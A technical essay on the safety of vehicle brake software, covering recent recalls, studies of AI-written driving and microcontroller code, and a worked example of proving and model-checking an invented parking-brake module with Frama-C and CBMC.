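Wrong data can also make a program fail. In 2025 GM recalled 1,191 electric pickup trucks whose brake software contained incorrect memory parameters. After a fault in the stability control, the warning light came on, but it might not stay on when the driver next started the truck. The driver could then set off without knowing that the system still needed repair.

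Nobody had crashed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V594* (2025), GM says its supplier noticed the problem on 11 June 2025 while testing software for future models. GM had corrected software in its factory by 24 June. Testing found the error, but only after the trucks had gone into production. To catch it earlier, a test would have had to create a fault, switch the truck off and on again, and check the light a second time. A proof of the program's logic could also miss such an error if the engineers proved the code with one set of parameters and the factory installed another.

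GM recalled about 2,890 Chevrolet Equinox EVs in January 2025. Deka (2025) reported that incorrect software in their brake modules could prevent the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, from braking as expected.

### Ford's park module

Engineers can also blame software for a fault that turns out to be mechanical. Ford's park module locks the transmission when the driver selects Park. In some vehicles the module did not always do this, so a parked vehicle could roll if its parking brake was off. Ford recalled 272,645 F-150 Lightning pickups, Mustang Mach-Es and hybrid Mavericks, and estimated that 1 percent of them had the defect. Ford's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V863* (2026) covers five months of the investigation.

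On 14 July 2025, a new Ford Mach-E at a Mexican factory stored a fault code indicating that it had not mechanically reached Park within 2.9 seconds of the command. When the operator shifted to Drive and back, Park engaged normally. The supplier took the module apart and found every component within specification. Mavericks and Lightnings used similar modules and had not had this problem, so Ford's engineers suspected an electrical or software problem specific to the Mach-E. More Mach-Es failed in the same way that summer, but each one recovered before anyone could find the cause.

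On 9 October, a Maverick at another factory showed the same fault, and this time engineers X-rayed the transmission. They found a pawl, a small locking lever, stuck against the sliding part that should have moved into the Park position. Simulations then showed that the parts could bind if the friction between them was high enough. Ford attributed the friction to variations in manufacturing or materials, combined with the design of the two surfaces.

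Ford chose to correct this mechanical problem with software that frees the slider if it sticks, so that Park can engage. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries. The parking brake normally gives some protection because it applies automatically whenever the driver selects Park, but it would not help if it were also faulty or if the driver had released it by hand.

The original software may have met its specification. If nobody had specified what to do when the slider stuck, neither a test nor a proof against that specification would have revealed the problem. The recall also gives the software a new safety task, and engineers have to test the new version on an intermittent fault in parts whose friction varies between vehicles.

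### GM's brake boosters

In August 2026, NHTSA opened a much larger investigation that presents a similar puzzle. It covers about 1.16 million vehicles that GM built, some of them for Honda. The vehicles share an electric brake booster, which adds to the force of the driver's foot. *Electronic Brake Module Component Failure*, the agency's opening summary, lists 745 separate reports, 22 crashes or fires and six injuries.

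GM attributes the failures it has examined to fractured spindles. The company says that after a fracture, anti-lock braking, stability control and brake assistance all keep working until the vehicle stops, then shut down. But NHTSA's *Electronic Brake Module Component Failure* (2026) also describes reports from drivers who lost brake assistance immediately, which do not fit GM's explanation. The agency has not blamed software, and a different mechanical fault could account for these reports.

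The investigation began with complaints about the 2023 Lyriq, which the anti-lock recall also covered. A Lyriq owner who reports that "the brakes failed" could therefore have had either problem. Complaints about the booster typically describe a hard pedal and a warning message, which may help investigators distinguish the two.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The best-known dispute over vehicle software concerns the throttle. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports that some had accelerated by themselves. The company blamed sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle control could also be a cause.

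NASA's engineers tested vehicles and components, analysed more than 280,000 lines of source code, and found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had described. In their 2011 report, they warned that this did not prove an electronic cause was impossible.

Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard a different assessment from Michael Barr, an expert on embedded software who had also studied the source code and who testified against Toyota. The case concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing the passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the software task that set the throttle opening and also ran some of the safeguards against a runaway throttle. The throttle could then stay open with those safeguards disabled. He added that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main memory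 could detect and correct such errors.

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Barr had described a way the software could fail, but nobody had a recording of that failure in Bookout's car, and a corrupted bit leaves no trace after the computer restarts. A civil jury only has to decide which explanation is more likely. The verdict therefore does not establish that software caused the crash, though NASA's report did not show the software to be safe either.

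### What recall data can show

The recalls show that serious faults in brake software can get past the checks of large, experienced manufacturers. Volvo's fault appeared only after a long wait, GM's anti-lock fault only after wheel movements in a certain order, and the fault in GM's pickups only after a restart. Test suites for new brake code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, should therefore include long runs, restarts and unusual sequences of events as well as single commands.

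Recall filings do not contain enough data to calculate a failure rate. If the 67,380 vehicles in GM's second recall had each been driven for an average of 400 hours, the 20 crashes would have occurred over about 27 million hours. That is one crash every 1.35 million hours, roughly 74 times the hardware benchmark of 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the 400 hours are a guess, and the crash count does not include failures that caused no crash. A driver who had nothing in the way and whose brakes worked on the second press may never have reported the failure. The filings also omit the size of the programs, so nobody can use them to calculate faults per line of code.

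The percentages in the filings are hard to compare because they may measure different things. Volvo estimated that 100 percent of its recalled cars had the defect, while GM estimated 1 percent for the Lyriqs in 2024. If all those Lyriqs ran the same faulty program, they all had the defect, and GM may have been estimating how many would ever show it. For Ford's sticking part, 1 percent more plausibly means that most vehicles have no defect.

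Manufacturers also change brake software outside recalls. In one bulletin, General Motors told dealers to reprogram the brake modules of certain Cadillac Optiqs and Chevrolet Equinox EVs, which could slow down less quickly during low-speed anti-lock braking when the road changed from smooth to rough. A count of recalls would miss corrections that companies make as routine service and faults that nobody has noticed. It would also leave out the many brake programs that have worked without trouble.

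The filings do not show whether a person, a rule-based generator or a language model wrote the code, and they have no field for this information. GM states that it provided the Lyriq software itself, and Volvo names Continental as the supplier. Some filings contain less detail. In June 2026 Chrysler's parent company recalled 11,980 Jeep Grand Wagoneers because "suspect software" could disable their stability control and electronic brake assistance, but it left the description of the cause blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* (2026).

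None of these filings attributes a fault to AI-written code. That is weak evidence in its favour, because a company could recall AI-written software without mentioning how it was written. The Lyriq software was probably developed conventionally, since GM began building the affected cars in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Conventionally developed brake code has faults too, but the Lyriq's failures do not show whether AI-written code has more or fewer. To compare the two, carmakers would need to record how each module was written, how many hours it has run, and every failure, including those that did not lead to a crash.

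## AI-written driving code checked by simulation, static analysis and review

Recall filings do not record whether AI wrote the code, so researchers have studied AI-written driving code directly. Most ran it in a simulator, and others checked it against coding rules or asked engineers for their opinions. The 2025 experiments used models that are now well behind the best, but the mistakes those models made are still useful for designing tests.

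### From simple braking to an evasive manoeuvre

*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on four tasks of increasing difficulty. The team, from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg, asked for Python partly to keep anyone from copying untested code into a car, since Python is unsuitable for production brakes.

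Each model made 20 attempts at each task, which gave 480 programs. A program succeeded only if it ran, passed every simulated scenario for its task and met general requirements such as staying on the road. In the hardest scenarios, another car cuts in 0.4 seconds ahead and brakes at once, while a skilled human driver needs about 0.75 seconds to react. In two of these scenarios, a third vehicle also blocks the lane the car would swerve into.

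| Task | GPT-4 (April 2024 version), successes out of 20 | Best of five open models, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right if a vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | 2 at most |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 |
| Change lanes to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

A model's success on the easy task was a poor guide to its success on the hard one. DeepSeek-r1 wrote the 17 working programs for the first task but none for cruise control, where the much smaller Mistral model wrote three.

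A companion paper, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), reports an attempt to repair the failures. The researchers' software turned the simulator's log into a short report, for example that the car had hit another vehicle after 13.3 seconds at 33 metres per second. It then sent this to the model with the faulty code and asked for a correction. GPT-4's first attempts again produced six working cruise controls and one working evasive manoeuvre out of 20, so the two papers probably describe the same runs and do not confirm each other.

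One round of correction repaired five of the 14 failed cruise-control programs and one evasive-manoeuvre program, but none from the open models. It also made six of GPT-4's evasive-manoeuvre programs worse, so that they crashed in some scenarios or would not run at all. These worse versions did no harm because the software kept the best version so far. An engineer who accepted each new version without repeating the tests could end up with a worse program.

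The same seven scenarios were used both to correct the programs and to judge the final result. A corrected program may therefore pass those seven scenarios but fail in others. To find out, the engineers would need to test it in scenarios that were not used to correct it.

### Typical faults

Nouri and colleagues also collected the most common mistakes in the failed programs. One concerned the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

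`ttc = gap / (own_speed - lead_speed)`

Most models wrote code that divides by zero when the two speeds are equal, which makes Python stop the program with an error. Equal speeds are not rare, because cruise control is meant to match the speed of the car ahead. In C, dividing by zero usually gives infinity for floating-point numbers, which would be harmless here, but it has no defined result for whole numbers. The formula also gives a negative result when the car ahead is pulling away, so a program that brakes whenever `ttc` is below two seconds would brake for no reason.

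Another fault was to treat the first vehicle in the simulator's list as the one in front:

`lead = vehicles[0]`

This works if the only other vehicle is ahead. If there is also a car in the next lane, the program may follow the wrong one. CodeGemma often made this mistake, and a test with only one other car could easily miss it.

Some programs requested the same lane change in two steps of their repeating cycle, so the simulator carried out two lane changes and the car left the road. This mistake is easy to make in code that runs in a cycle, because the vehicle ahead that prompted the first request is still there 10 milliseconds later. The program has to record that it has already made the request.

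GPT-4's code nearly always ran, but it sometimes changed lanes too late because GPT-4 had set the wrong safety distance. The team had deliberately left such values out of the task description; an engineer would normally take them from a standard or from measurements. A wrong threshold is harder to notice than a software crash because the program works normally until a situation requires a larger margin.

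### Three cruise controllers

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write an adaptive cruise control in C++. Each program had to compile, pass static analysis with Cppcheck, and pass unit tests, which test one function at a time. If a program failed, the model tried again. Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model could not tailor its code to them. Programs that passed then controlled a car in the CARLA simulator as it followed another car that changed speed at random.

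In three separate runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass the checks that came before the simulation. About half of those attempts were at passing the unit tests. All three finished controllers stayed about 10 metres behind the car ahead, mostly between 8 and 12, and braked at no more than 5 metres per second squared.

The experiment shows that a small model can produce a plausible controller with enough attempts and automatic checks, but three successes are too few to show how reliably it does so. Even if 63 percent of finished controllers were faulty, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting three good ones in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

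The specification applied the braking limit only when no emergency braking was under way, yet the paper counts it as a success that the controllers stayed within the limit even in emergencies. Gentle braking makes sense for a cruise control if a separate emergency system can brake harder, but it is dangerous without one. On a dry road a car can brake at roughly 9 metres per second squared, which stops it from 100 kilometres an hour in 43 metres. At 5 metres per second squared it needs 77 metres, and it is still travelling at 67 kilometres an hour after the first 43.

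The 10-metre gap makes this worse. If both cars are travelling at the same speed v when the one ahead brakes at 9 m/s² and the one behind brakes at 5 m/s² with no delay, the car behind needs v²/10 − v²/18 metres more to stop. That exceeds 10 metres at speeds above 54 kilometres an hour. A simulation that checks only the distance in normal following and the maximum braking would pass a controller that cannot avoid this collision.

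*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) reports an emergency braking demonstration in the CARLA simulator, in which AI-written code calculated the time to collision and triggered the brakes for a stationary obstacle. A stationary obstacle is the easiest case for this calculation, because the closing speed is the car's own speed and reaches zero only when the car has stopped.

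### Obeying coding rules

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C. The code had to calculate checksums, numbers used to detect whether data has changed in transmission. Each chatbot got one attempt, and a static analysis tool counted the violations. DeepSeek's code had 13, ChatGPT's 18, Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67.

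DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. The counts are a crude measure of quality, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Each chatbot also chose its own checksum methods, so the ranking might change with another attempt.

Rule violations are among the easier problems to fix, because a tool can list them and the model can then revise its code. All five chatbots could correct a violation once Umer pointed it out. Kirchner and Knoll's much smaller model needed only about four attempts to pass Cppcheck, which checks only some of the rules.

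The rules prevent real errors. The rule that the chatbots' code broke most often forbids silent conversion between signed numbers and unsigned ones, which can't be negative. If a parking brake program stores a motor current of −5 as an unsigned 16-bit number, the value becomes 65,531. The software could treat this as a very large clamping current and stop the motor before the pads have touched the disc.

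But no coding rule can tell which of these two lines is right:

`if (speed_kmh < 5U) { clamp(); }`

`if (speed_kmh > 5U) { clamp(); }`

Two programs can follow the same coding rules equally well even if one applies the parking brake when the car is almost at a standstill and the other applies it on the motorway. To tell them apart, someone has to test, review or prove the code against a requirement for when the brake should be applied.

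### When a model tests its own code

A language model can also write the tests, but the tests may repeat a mistake made in the code. Suppose a parking brake must clamp harder on slopes steeper than 20 percent, which is about 11 degrees. A model that misreads this as 20 degrees writes code that adds force only above 20 degrees. It then tests the code at 10 and 25 degrees, and both tests pass. On a 15-degree hill the brake clamps too weakly and the car may roll.

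*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs. A second AI agent can write better tests only if it does not pick up the first agent's interpretation of the requirement from its code, explanations or tests. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread the requirement in the same way.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models on short Python tasks. They collected faulty AI-written programs and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written independently of the code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. Both figures are low partly because the team kept the faults that were hardest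 to expose. The gap between them is more informative, and it suggests that writing the tests from the requirements before any code exists is a simple precaution.

Tests can also be correct but incomplete. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pump that must start when a tank's level falls below 30, stop when it rises above 80 and otherwise carry on as before. A model may write passing tests for a low level and a high one but never test a level in between. It may also fail to test whether the pump stops when the sensor stops sending readings.

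These gaps matter more as models take on longer jobs. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and decide when it has finished. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the agent's earlier work in a Python project. The agents completed 95 percent of individual requests but only 51 percent of the chains. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67 percent of the chains.

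The agents typically stopped once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. In 23 to 43 percent of attempts, depending on the model, carrying out a later request also broke something that had worked before. This is one more reason to retest a brake module after every change.

The agents completed 59 percent of chains, instead of 51 percent, when they were told only that their code had failed outside verification and given one chance to repair it. Code that had passed the outside tests was nearly as good a basis for further work as human-written code.

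### Review by people and by models

There is little measured evidence of how many faults human review catches in AI-written code, though engineers often propose it as the safeguard. Nouri and colleagues showed a recorded demonstration of their simulation software to 11 experts at two carmakers. Seven rated it very useful and the other four rated it useful. The experts expected it to save time in early design, but insisted that people must still review and test any code meant for production.

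An earlier user study by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found that programmers often failed to understand AI-written code or judge whether it was correct. But three experts with experience of reviewing such code said it was easy to understand, and one of them found it easier than code written by people. Reviewers can still miss faults in code that is easy to read. The line `lead = vehicles[0]` is readable, but a reviewer will spot the mistake only by asking how the simulator orders its list. Most of the experts were also managers, product owners or safety specialists, and only one was listed as a programmer.

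In their six-model paper, Nouri and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by mixing programs that have already failed in simulation with the ones sent for review, and counting how many of the failed programs the reviewers reject. This would also discourage people from trusting the model too readily. A reviewer who rejected 20 faulty programs out of 20 would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, a miss rate below 14 percent. That result would be useful but far from enough for a brake, and the sample would not include subtle faults that the simulator had missed.

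AI reviewers could read far more code than people can. Cuadron and Gupta tested some of their models as reviewers by asking them whether a finished program was correct. The models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They may do better on narrower questions, such as whether any path through a module releases the brake with the ignition off.

### Newer models and real microcontrollers

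The best models now write working control code most of the time, so GPT-4's single success in 20 attempts at the evasive manoeuvre does not show what current models can do. Because the 2026 experiments used different tasks, they do not measure progress exactly.

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested seven models on five control tasks for a simulated ESP32, a common microcontroller. In one task, which resembles a parking brake's release logic, a pressure vessel must stay vented until both the pressure sensor and the door sensor have sent valid readings, and an open door must override everything else. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs when it had to check its own work. It failed once, on the hardest task, a sequence of filtering, settling and draining that had to restart correctly after a disturbance. With so few runs, its true success rate could be between 70 and 99 percent.

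The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed eight of 15 runs when it could test its own code and ten when it had to submit its first attempt untested. The difference may be due to chance, but these results don't show that self-testing helped.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a much larger experiment with 598 microcontroller tasks, simulating the processor together with its sensors, displays, motors and circuits. When the models could see only compiler errors, 99.7 percent of their programs compiled, but 19.9 percent of those failed when run. When the models could also change sensor readings, press buttons and watch the results, the overall pass rate rose from about 80 to 89 percent. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2 percent.

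Simply letting the models run a program and read its printed output hardly helped. In one task, a program never switched its light sensor into ultraviolet mode, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. The model accepted this because an indoor sensor would normally show zero. It found the fault only when it could set the ultraviolet level itself and saw that the reading didn't change. Similarly, a parking brake program that always reads zero motor current seems correct while the motor is off.

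In 43 percent of the remaining failures, the simulator's output showed the fault, but the model failed to detect it. In another 35 percent, the model had tested the code only with normal inputs. These failures point to weak testing as well as weak programming, and engineers could reduce them by supplying their own list of unusual inputs.

The team also loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards, including 30 that had passed in simulation and 30 that had failed. The board and simulation results matched for 59. The exception was a compass program that failed in simulation but appeared to work on the board, because the board's sensor was a copy that did not behave as the original's datasheet specified. All 30 programs that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards, which is good evidence for the simulator, though 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly one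 in ten.

The tasks included a line-following robot with two motors, but none involved brakes. An error by a small robot does little harm, and its program does not have to handle hot brake discs, worn gears or a failing battery.

### Higher scores and rare failures

A benchmark score is the share of a model's programs that pass certain tests, so it does not measure how often a program that has passed will fail in use. Suppose 80 percent of one model's programs pass and 98 percent of another's do. Once engineers discard the programs that fail, any faults left in either model's programs are ones that the tests did not trigger. The better model's programs probably contain fewer of these faults too, but the scores do not show how many fewer.

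EmbedGym's tests are short. Its 598 tasks contain 1,485 changes of input and 2,749 checks, or about two and a half changes and four or five checks per task. One sample test ends after 2.5 seconds, which is 250 calls of a module that runs every 10 milliseconds. The benchmark for loss of braking is at most one failure in 36 trillion calls. Software with Volvo's brake fault, which appeared only after a long coast downhill, would have passed any 2.5-second test.

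Better models make the other checks more productive. Engineers waste less time on code that does not run, which leaves more time for long simulations and for testing restarts and faulty sensors. A higher score can also justify somewhat more confidence, before testing starts, that a new module has no dangerous fault. But even passing all 598 tasks would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 200 of a model's programs fail tests of this kind.

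## How a proof of control code works, on a parking brake example

A test checks one sequence of inputs, while a proof covers every sequence, including those nobody thought to try. The example below is a small parking brake module. It is invented and much simpler than production code, but it contains a realistic mistake that tests with full branch coverage do not reveal.

### The module and its requirements

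A scheduler calls the module every 10 milliseconds and passes it two values. `apply` is true while the driver's latest request is to apply the brake, and becomes false when the driver asks to release it. (Another module has already checked the ignition and the other conditions for release.) `tight` is true when the motor current shows full clamping, which normally takes 80 cycles, or 0.8 seconds. The module has four requirements:

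1. When the driver asks for the brake, the motor clamps until the brake is tight or the module reports a fault.
2. If the brake is still not tight after 200 clamping cycles in a row, the module stops the motor and reports a fault. It never reports one earlier.
3. After full clamping or a fault, the motor stays off until the driver asks for release.
4. When the driver asks for release, the motor opens the brake and the module clears any fault report.

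```c
#define LIMIT 200                   /* 200 cycles = 2 seconds */
enum { OFF, CLAMP, OPEN };          /* motor commands */
static int  count = 0;              /* clamping cycles so far */
static bool ended = false;          /* clamped, or given up */
static bool fault = false;          /* fault report */

int brake_step(bool apply, bool tight)
{
    int motor = OFF;
    if (!apply) {                   /* release or cancel */
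        motor = OPEN;
        ended = false;
        fault = false;
    } else if (ended) {
        motor = OFF;
    } else if (tight) {             /* fully clamped */
        ended = true;
        count = 0;
    } else if (count == LIMIT) {    /* took too long */
        ended = true;
        fault = true;
        count = 0;
    } else {
        motor = CLAMP;
        count = count + 1;
    }
    return motor;
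}
```

The three `static` variables keep their values between calls. When the motor opens the brake, a limit switch stops the motor at the end of its travel, so the code does not have to stop it.

### Three tests that pass

| Test | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal clamp | `apply` true; `tight` false for 80 calls, then true for two | Motor clamps for 80 cycles, then stays off; no fault |
| Blocked motor | `apply` true and `tight` false for 201 calls | Motor clamps for 200 cycles, then stops; fault reported |
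| Release | `apply` false after a normal clamp | Motor opens the brake; no fault |

All three results are correct, and together the tests run every branch. Each decision depends on a single condition, so the tests also achieve full MC/DC.

Now suppose a weak battery makes the motor turn slowly on a cold morning. The driver applies the brake, cancels after 150 cycles because it is still not tight, and starts the engine. The module opens the brake. The battery voltage recovers, and the driver applies the brake again. The motor now needs its normal 80 cycles, but the module stops it after 50 and reports a fault. The brake is half clamped, and on a slope the car may roll.

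The module stopped early because `count` was still at 150. The programmer reset it where an attempt succeeds and where an attempt fails, but forgot to reset it where an attempt is cancelled. With a healthy battery, three attempts cancelled after 50 cycles each would have the same effect. If the driver releases the brake and tries again, it works because the fault report has reset the counter, so a mechanic would probably find nothing wrong.

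Even an engineer who tests a cancellation could miss this. If the test cancels the first attempt after 20 cycles and then clamps normally, the counter reaches only 100 and the test passes. The second attempt fails only if the first lasts more than 120 cycles.

### The requirement as a contract

Requirement 2 concerns 200 cycles in a row, but an ACSL function contract describes only a single call. Dordowsky (2015), in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*, had the same problem with software for a military helicopter. Every half second, a function compared two temperature sensors, and it had to tolerate two discrepancies in a row before reporting an error. Dordowsky solved the problem with a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and cannot affect the program. *AutoReq* (2017) handles timing requirements for control systems in a similar way, by translating them into conditions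 on the program's state.

For the parking brake, a ghost variable called `driven` can hold the number of consecutive cycles in which the module has told the motor to clamp. It starts at zero, and one line just before `return motor;` updates it:

```c
//@ ghost driven = (motor == CLAMP) ? driven + 1 : 0;
```

Unlike `count`, it goes back to zero in every cycle in which the motor is not clamping. The second sentence of requirement 2 then becomes a postcondition, one of the contract's guarantees:

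```c
ensures fault && !\old(fault) ==> \old(driven) == LIMIT;
```

The arrow means "implies", and `\old` refers to a value before the call, so if a call turns the fault report on, the motor must have been clamping for the previous 200 cycles. In ACSL, `requires` marks a precondition, which must hold before a call.

To write the contract, the engineer must decide whether the fault comes in the 200th cycle or the one after it. Dordowsky found this kind of inaccuracy in the written specification for the helicopter software, which was misleading about the number of consecutive discrepancies, although the code was right.

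### Working backwards from the postcondition

Frama-C's proof plug-in, WP, is named after the "weakest precondition", the least that must be true before a piece of code runs for a given condition to be true afterwards. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the assignment `x = x + 1`. For x > 0 to hold afterwards, x + 1 > 0 must hold before, so WP replaces x with x + 1 in the condition. It works backwards through the function in this way, one instruction at a time, until it reaches the beginning. It then has to show that the contract's preconditions imply the resulting condition.

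Only one branch of the brake module turns the fault report on. The program gets there if `apply` is true, `ended` and `tight` are false, and `count` is 200. Working backwards through that branch gives this proof obligation:

apply ∧ ¬ended ∧ ¬tight ∧ ¬fault ∧ count = 200 ⟹ driven = 200

WP passes each such formula to a solver, a program like Alt-Ergo or Z3 that determines whether any values could make the formula false. If none can, the obligation is proved. Here some values can, for example a `count` of 200 and a `driven` of 50, so the proof fails.

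Those are the values at the end of the cold-morning sequence, but the failed proof doesn't yet show that the code is wrong. The obligation would fail for a correct module too, because the contract doesn't connect `count` with `driven`. *AutoACSL* (2026) describes an unproved obligation as a sign of either a possible bug or an incomplete specification, and the engineer has to find out which.

### The invariant

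The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before every call and that every call keeps true. The current version of WP does not support invariants for global variables directly, so the engineer writes the same statement as a precondition and as a postcondition:

```c
/*@ requires count == driven && 0 <= count <= LIMIT;
    requires ended ==> count == 0;
    assigns  count, ended, fault, driven;
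    ensures  count == driven && 0 <= count <= LIMIT;
    ensures  ended ==> count == 0;
    ensures  fault && !\old(fault) ==> \old(driven) == LIMIT;
*/
```

The `assigns` line lists the variables that the function may change. With the invariant in place, the solver can prove the fault obligation, since `count` is 200 and `driven` equals `count`. The obligation that now fails is the one for keeping `count` and `driven` equal, and it fails in the branch for release and cancellation. There the motor command is `OPEN`, so the ghost line sets `driven` to zero, and `count` has to be zero as well. No line in that branch changes `count`, so it must have been zero before the call:

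¬apply ∧ ¬ended ∧ count = driven ∧ 0 ≤ count ≤ 200 ⟹ count = 0

The formula is false when both counters are at 150. This time the values describe a real error, because the module reaches that state whenever the driver cancels after 150 cycles. The proof attempt locates the faulty branch without anyone having to think of the cold-morning case.

WP normally produces one obligation for each postcondition, covering all branches, but an option splits it by branch so that the engineer can see where it fails. WP can also query some solvers for values that break an obligation, though Baudin and colleagues warn that these values may not be enough to make the obligation false in practice.

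The repair is one line, `count = 0;`, in the first branch. Working backwards through it replaces `count` with 0, so the obligation becomes 0 = 0. The remaining branches are just as simple, because both counters go up by one when the motor clamps and end at zero in every other branch.

The invariant holds when the car starts, because both counters are zero and `ended` is false. Every call preserves it, so it holds after the first call, then after the second, and so on for as long as the module runs. The solver therefore needs to examine only one call. *From Design to Implementation* (2013) uses the same structure in a code generator for control systems. The generator writes one function for start-up and another for a single cycle, and an engineer can prove that the stored values stay within bounds by examining only the second function.

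### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking searches for a complete sequence of steps that leads to a failure. The engineer writes the requirement as an assertion, a condition that the program must satisfy at a given point, and adds a loop that calls the module with arbitrary inputs. The tool unrolls this loop a fixed number of times and translates the unrolled code into one large formula. A solver then searches for inputs that make the assertion fail.

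*The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes CBMC, a widely used tool of this kind. When CBMC finds a violation, it can print the inputs and each step leading to the violation. For the faulty brake module, this might be a list of 202 calls: 150 that clamp, one that cancels, 50 more that clamp, and one that reports the fault. An engineer can replay the list as a test, which is easier than working out how both counters reached 150.

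A check of 201 calls would find nothing, because every failing sequence needs at least 202 calls for the counter to reach 200 and the driver to cancel at some point. Kroening and colleagues show the same effect in a small program whose error appears when the tool unrolls a loop twice but not once. Tools can raise the limit step by step, as *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) explains, but any fixed limit can still miss a longer sequence. Volvo's brake fault, for example, would have taken thousands of calls to appear. For the parking brake, the engineer could set `LIMIT` to 3 during the check, which would cut the shortest failure to five calls.

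If CBMC checked 1,000 calls of the repaired code and found no errors, the result would cover only the first ten seconds after start-up. To cover any length of time, the engineer can have CBMC start from an arbitrary state, assume the invariant, run one call and check that the invariant still holds. Because the function contains no loops, this is as general as the proof with WP, but somebody has to find the invariant first.

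In both methods, an impossible assumption makes the check worthless. If the preconditions contradict each other, no call can satisfy them, and the solver can prove any postcondition. WP offers "smoke tests" that try to derive a contradiction from the preconditions. Finding one shows that the contract is faulty, but the tests can miss contradictions. CBMC can also report "verification successful" for a program with no assertions, so engineers should look at what the tool checked as well as the result.

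### Abstract interpretation and run-time errors

By default, WP assumes that the program never causes a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or calculating a number too large for its variable. In *Experience Report* (2021), which describes university courses on Frama-C, WP proves that a function that calculates −x meets its contract. But the smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so −x does not fit when x is the smallest integer. WP has an option that automatically adds an obligation to rule out this overflow, and with that obligation the proof fails.

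Abstract interpretation is another way to rule out such errors. A tool such as Eva, a Frama-C plug-in, analyzes the program using ranges of values instead of single values. The only calculation in the brake module is `count + 1`, which cannot overflow if the tool establishes that `count` always stays between 0 and 200. This result holds for every sequence of inputs and requires no contract.

Eva's result is the same for the faulty module and the repaired one, because `count` stays between 0 and 200 in both. Ranges alone do not show that `count` and `driven` no longer match, so they cannot prove requirement 2. They can also include values the program never produces, which leads to warnings about errors that cannot occur. Amilon and colleagues treat the two plug-ins as complementary, with WP proving what a function does and Eva supplying ranges that help exclude run-time errors.

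### What each method costs in human work

Most of the work in a deductive proof, the kind that WP produces, goes into the contract. Amilon and colleagues spent about two person-weeks on each of two Scania modules that engineers had written. The module that monitors steering fluid has 88 lines of C. Its contracts take 127 lines, and those for the outside functions it calls take another 109. Once the contracts were written, proving all 80 obligations took 8.4 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and proving all 86 for the second module, a gearbox controller, took 14.8 seconds. Much of the effort went into modelling the table of values that Scania's modules share and, for the steering fluid module, interpreting poorly written requirements.

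The solver can also fail to complete a proof. In Dordowsky's study, it proved 243 of 265 obligations but ran out of time on 15 of the others, and Dordowsky could not establish why. Dordowsky therefore recommended the method only for highly critical code and with an experienced consultant available. WP has improved since 2015, for example by reporting values that break an obligation, but the engineer still has to find the invariants.

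Bounded model checking can take less work per line. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) cites a report from Amazon Web Services that a new engineer needed a month to verify 1,500 lines. However, the study is about memory errors, which can be defined without reference to what the program is for. To check a parking brake, someone also has to write down when the brake may report a fault. Abstract interpretation needs the least preparation, and engineers spend most of their time on it sorting real errors from false warnings.

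### What the finished proof establishes

The contract so far covers only the rule against early fault reports. A program that always left the motor off would satisfy it perfectly. The other requirements need postconditions of their own:

```c
ensures !apply ==> \result == OPEN && !fault && !ended;
ensures apply && \old(ended) ==> \result == OFF && ended;
ensures apply && tight ==> \result == OFF && ended;
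ensures apply && !tight && !\old(ended) && \old(driven) == LIMIT
        ==> \result == OFF && fault && ended;
ensures apply && !tight && !\old(ended) && \old(driven) < LIMIT
        ==> \result == CLAMP;
```

It is easy to leave something out of a contract. Without `!ended` in the first line, this one would allow a module that never clamps again after its first release. Dordowsky found a similar gap in the helicopter specification, which in some cases omitted the requirement that a stored value stay the same. Patil and colleagues consider complete specifications rare in industry.

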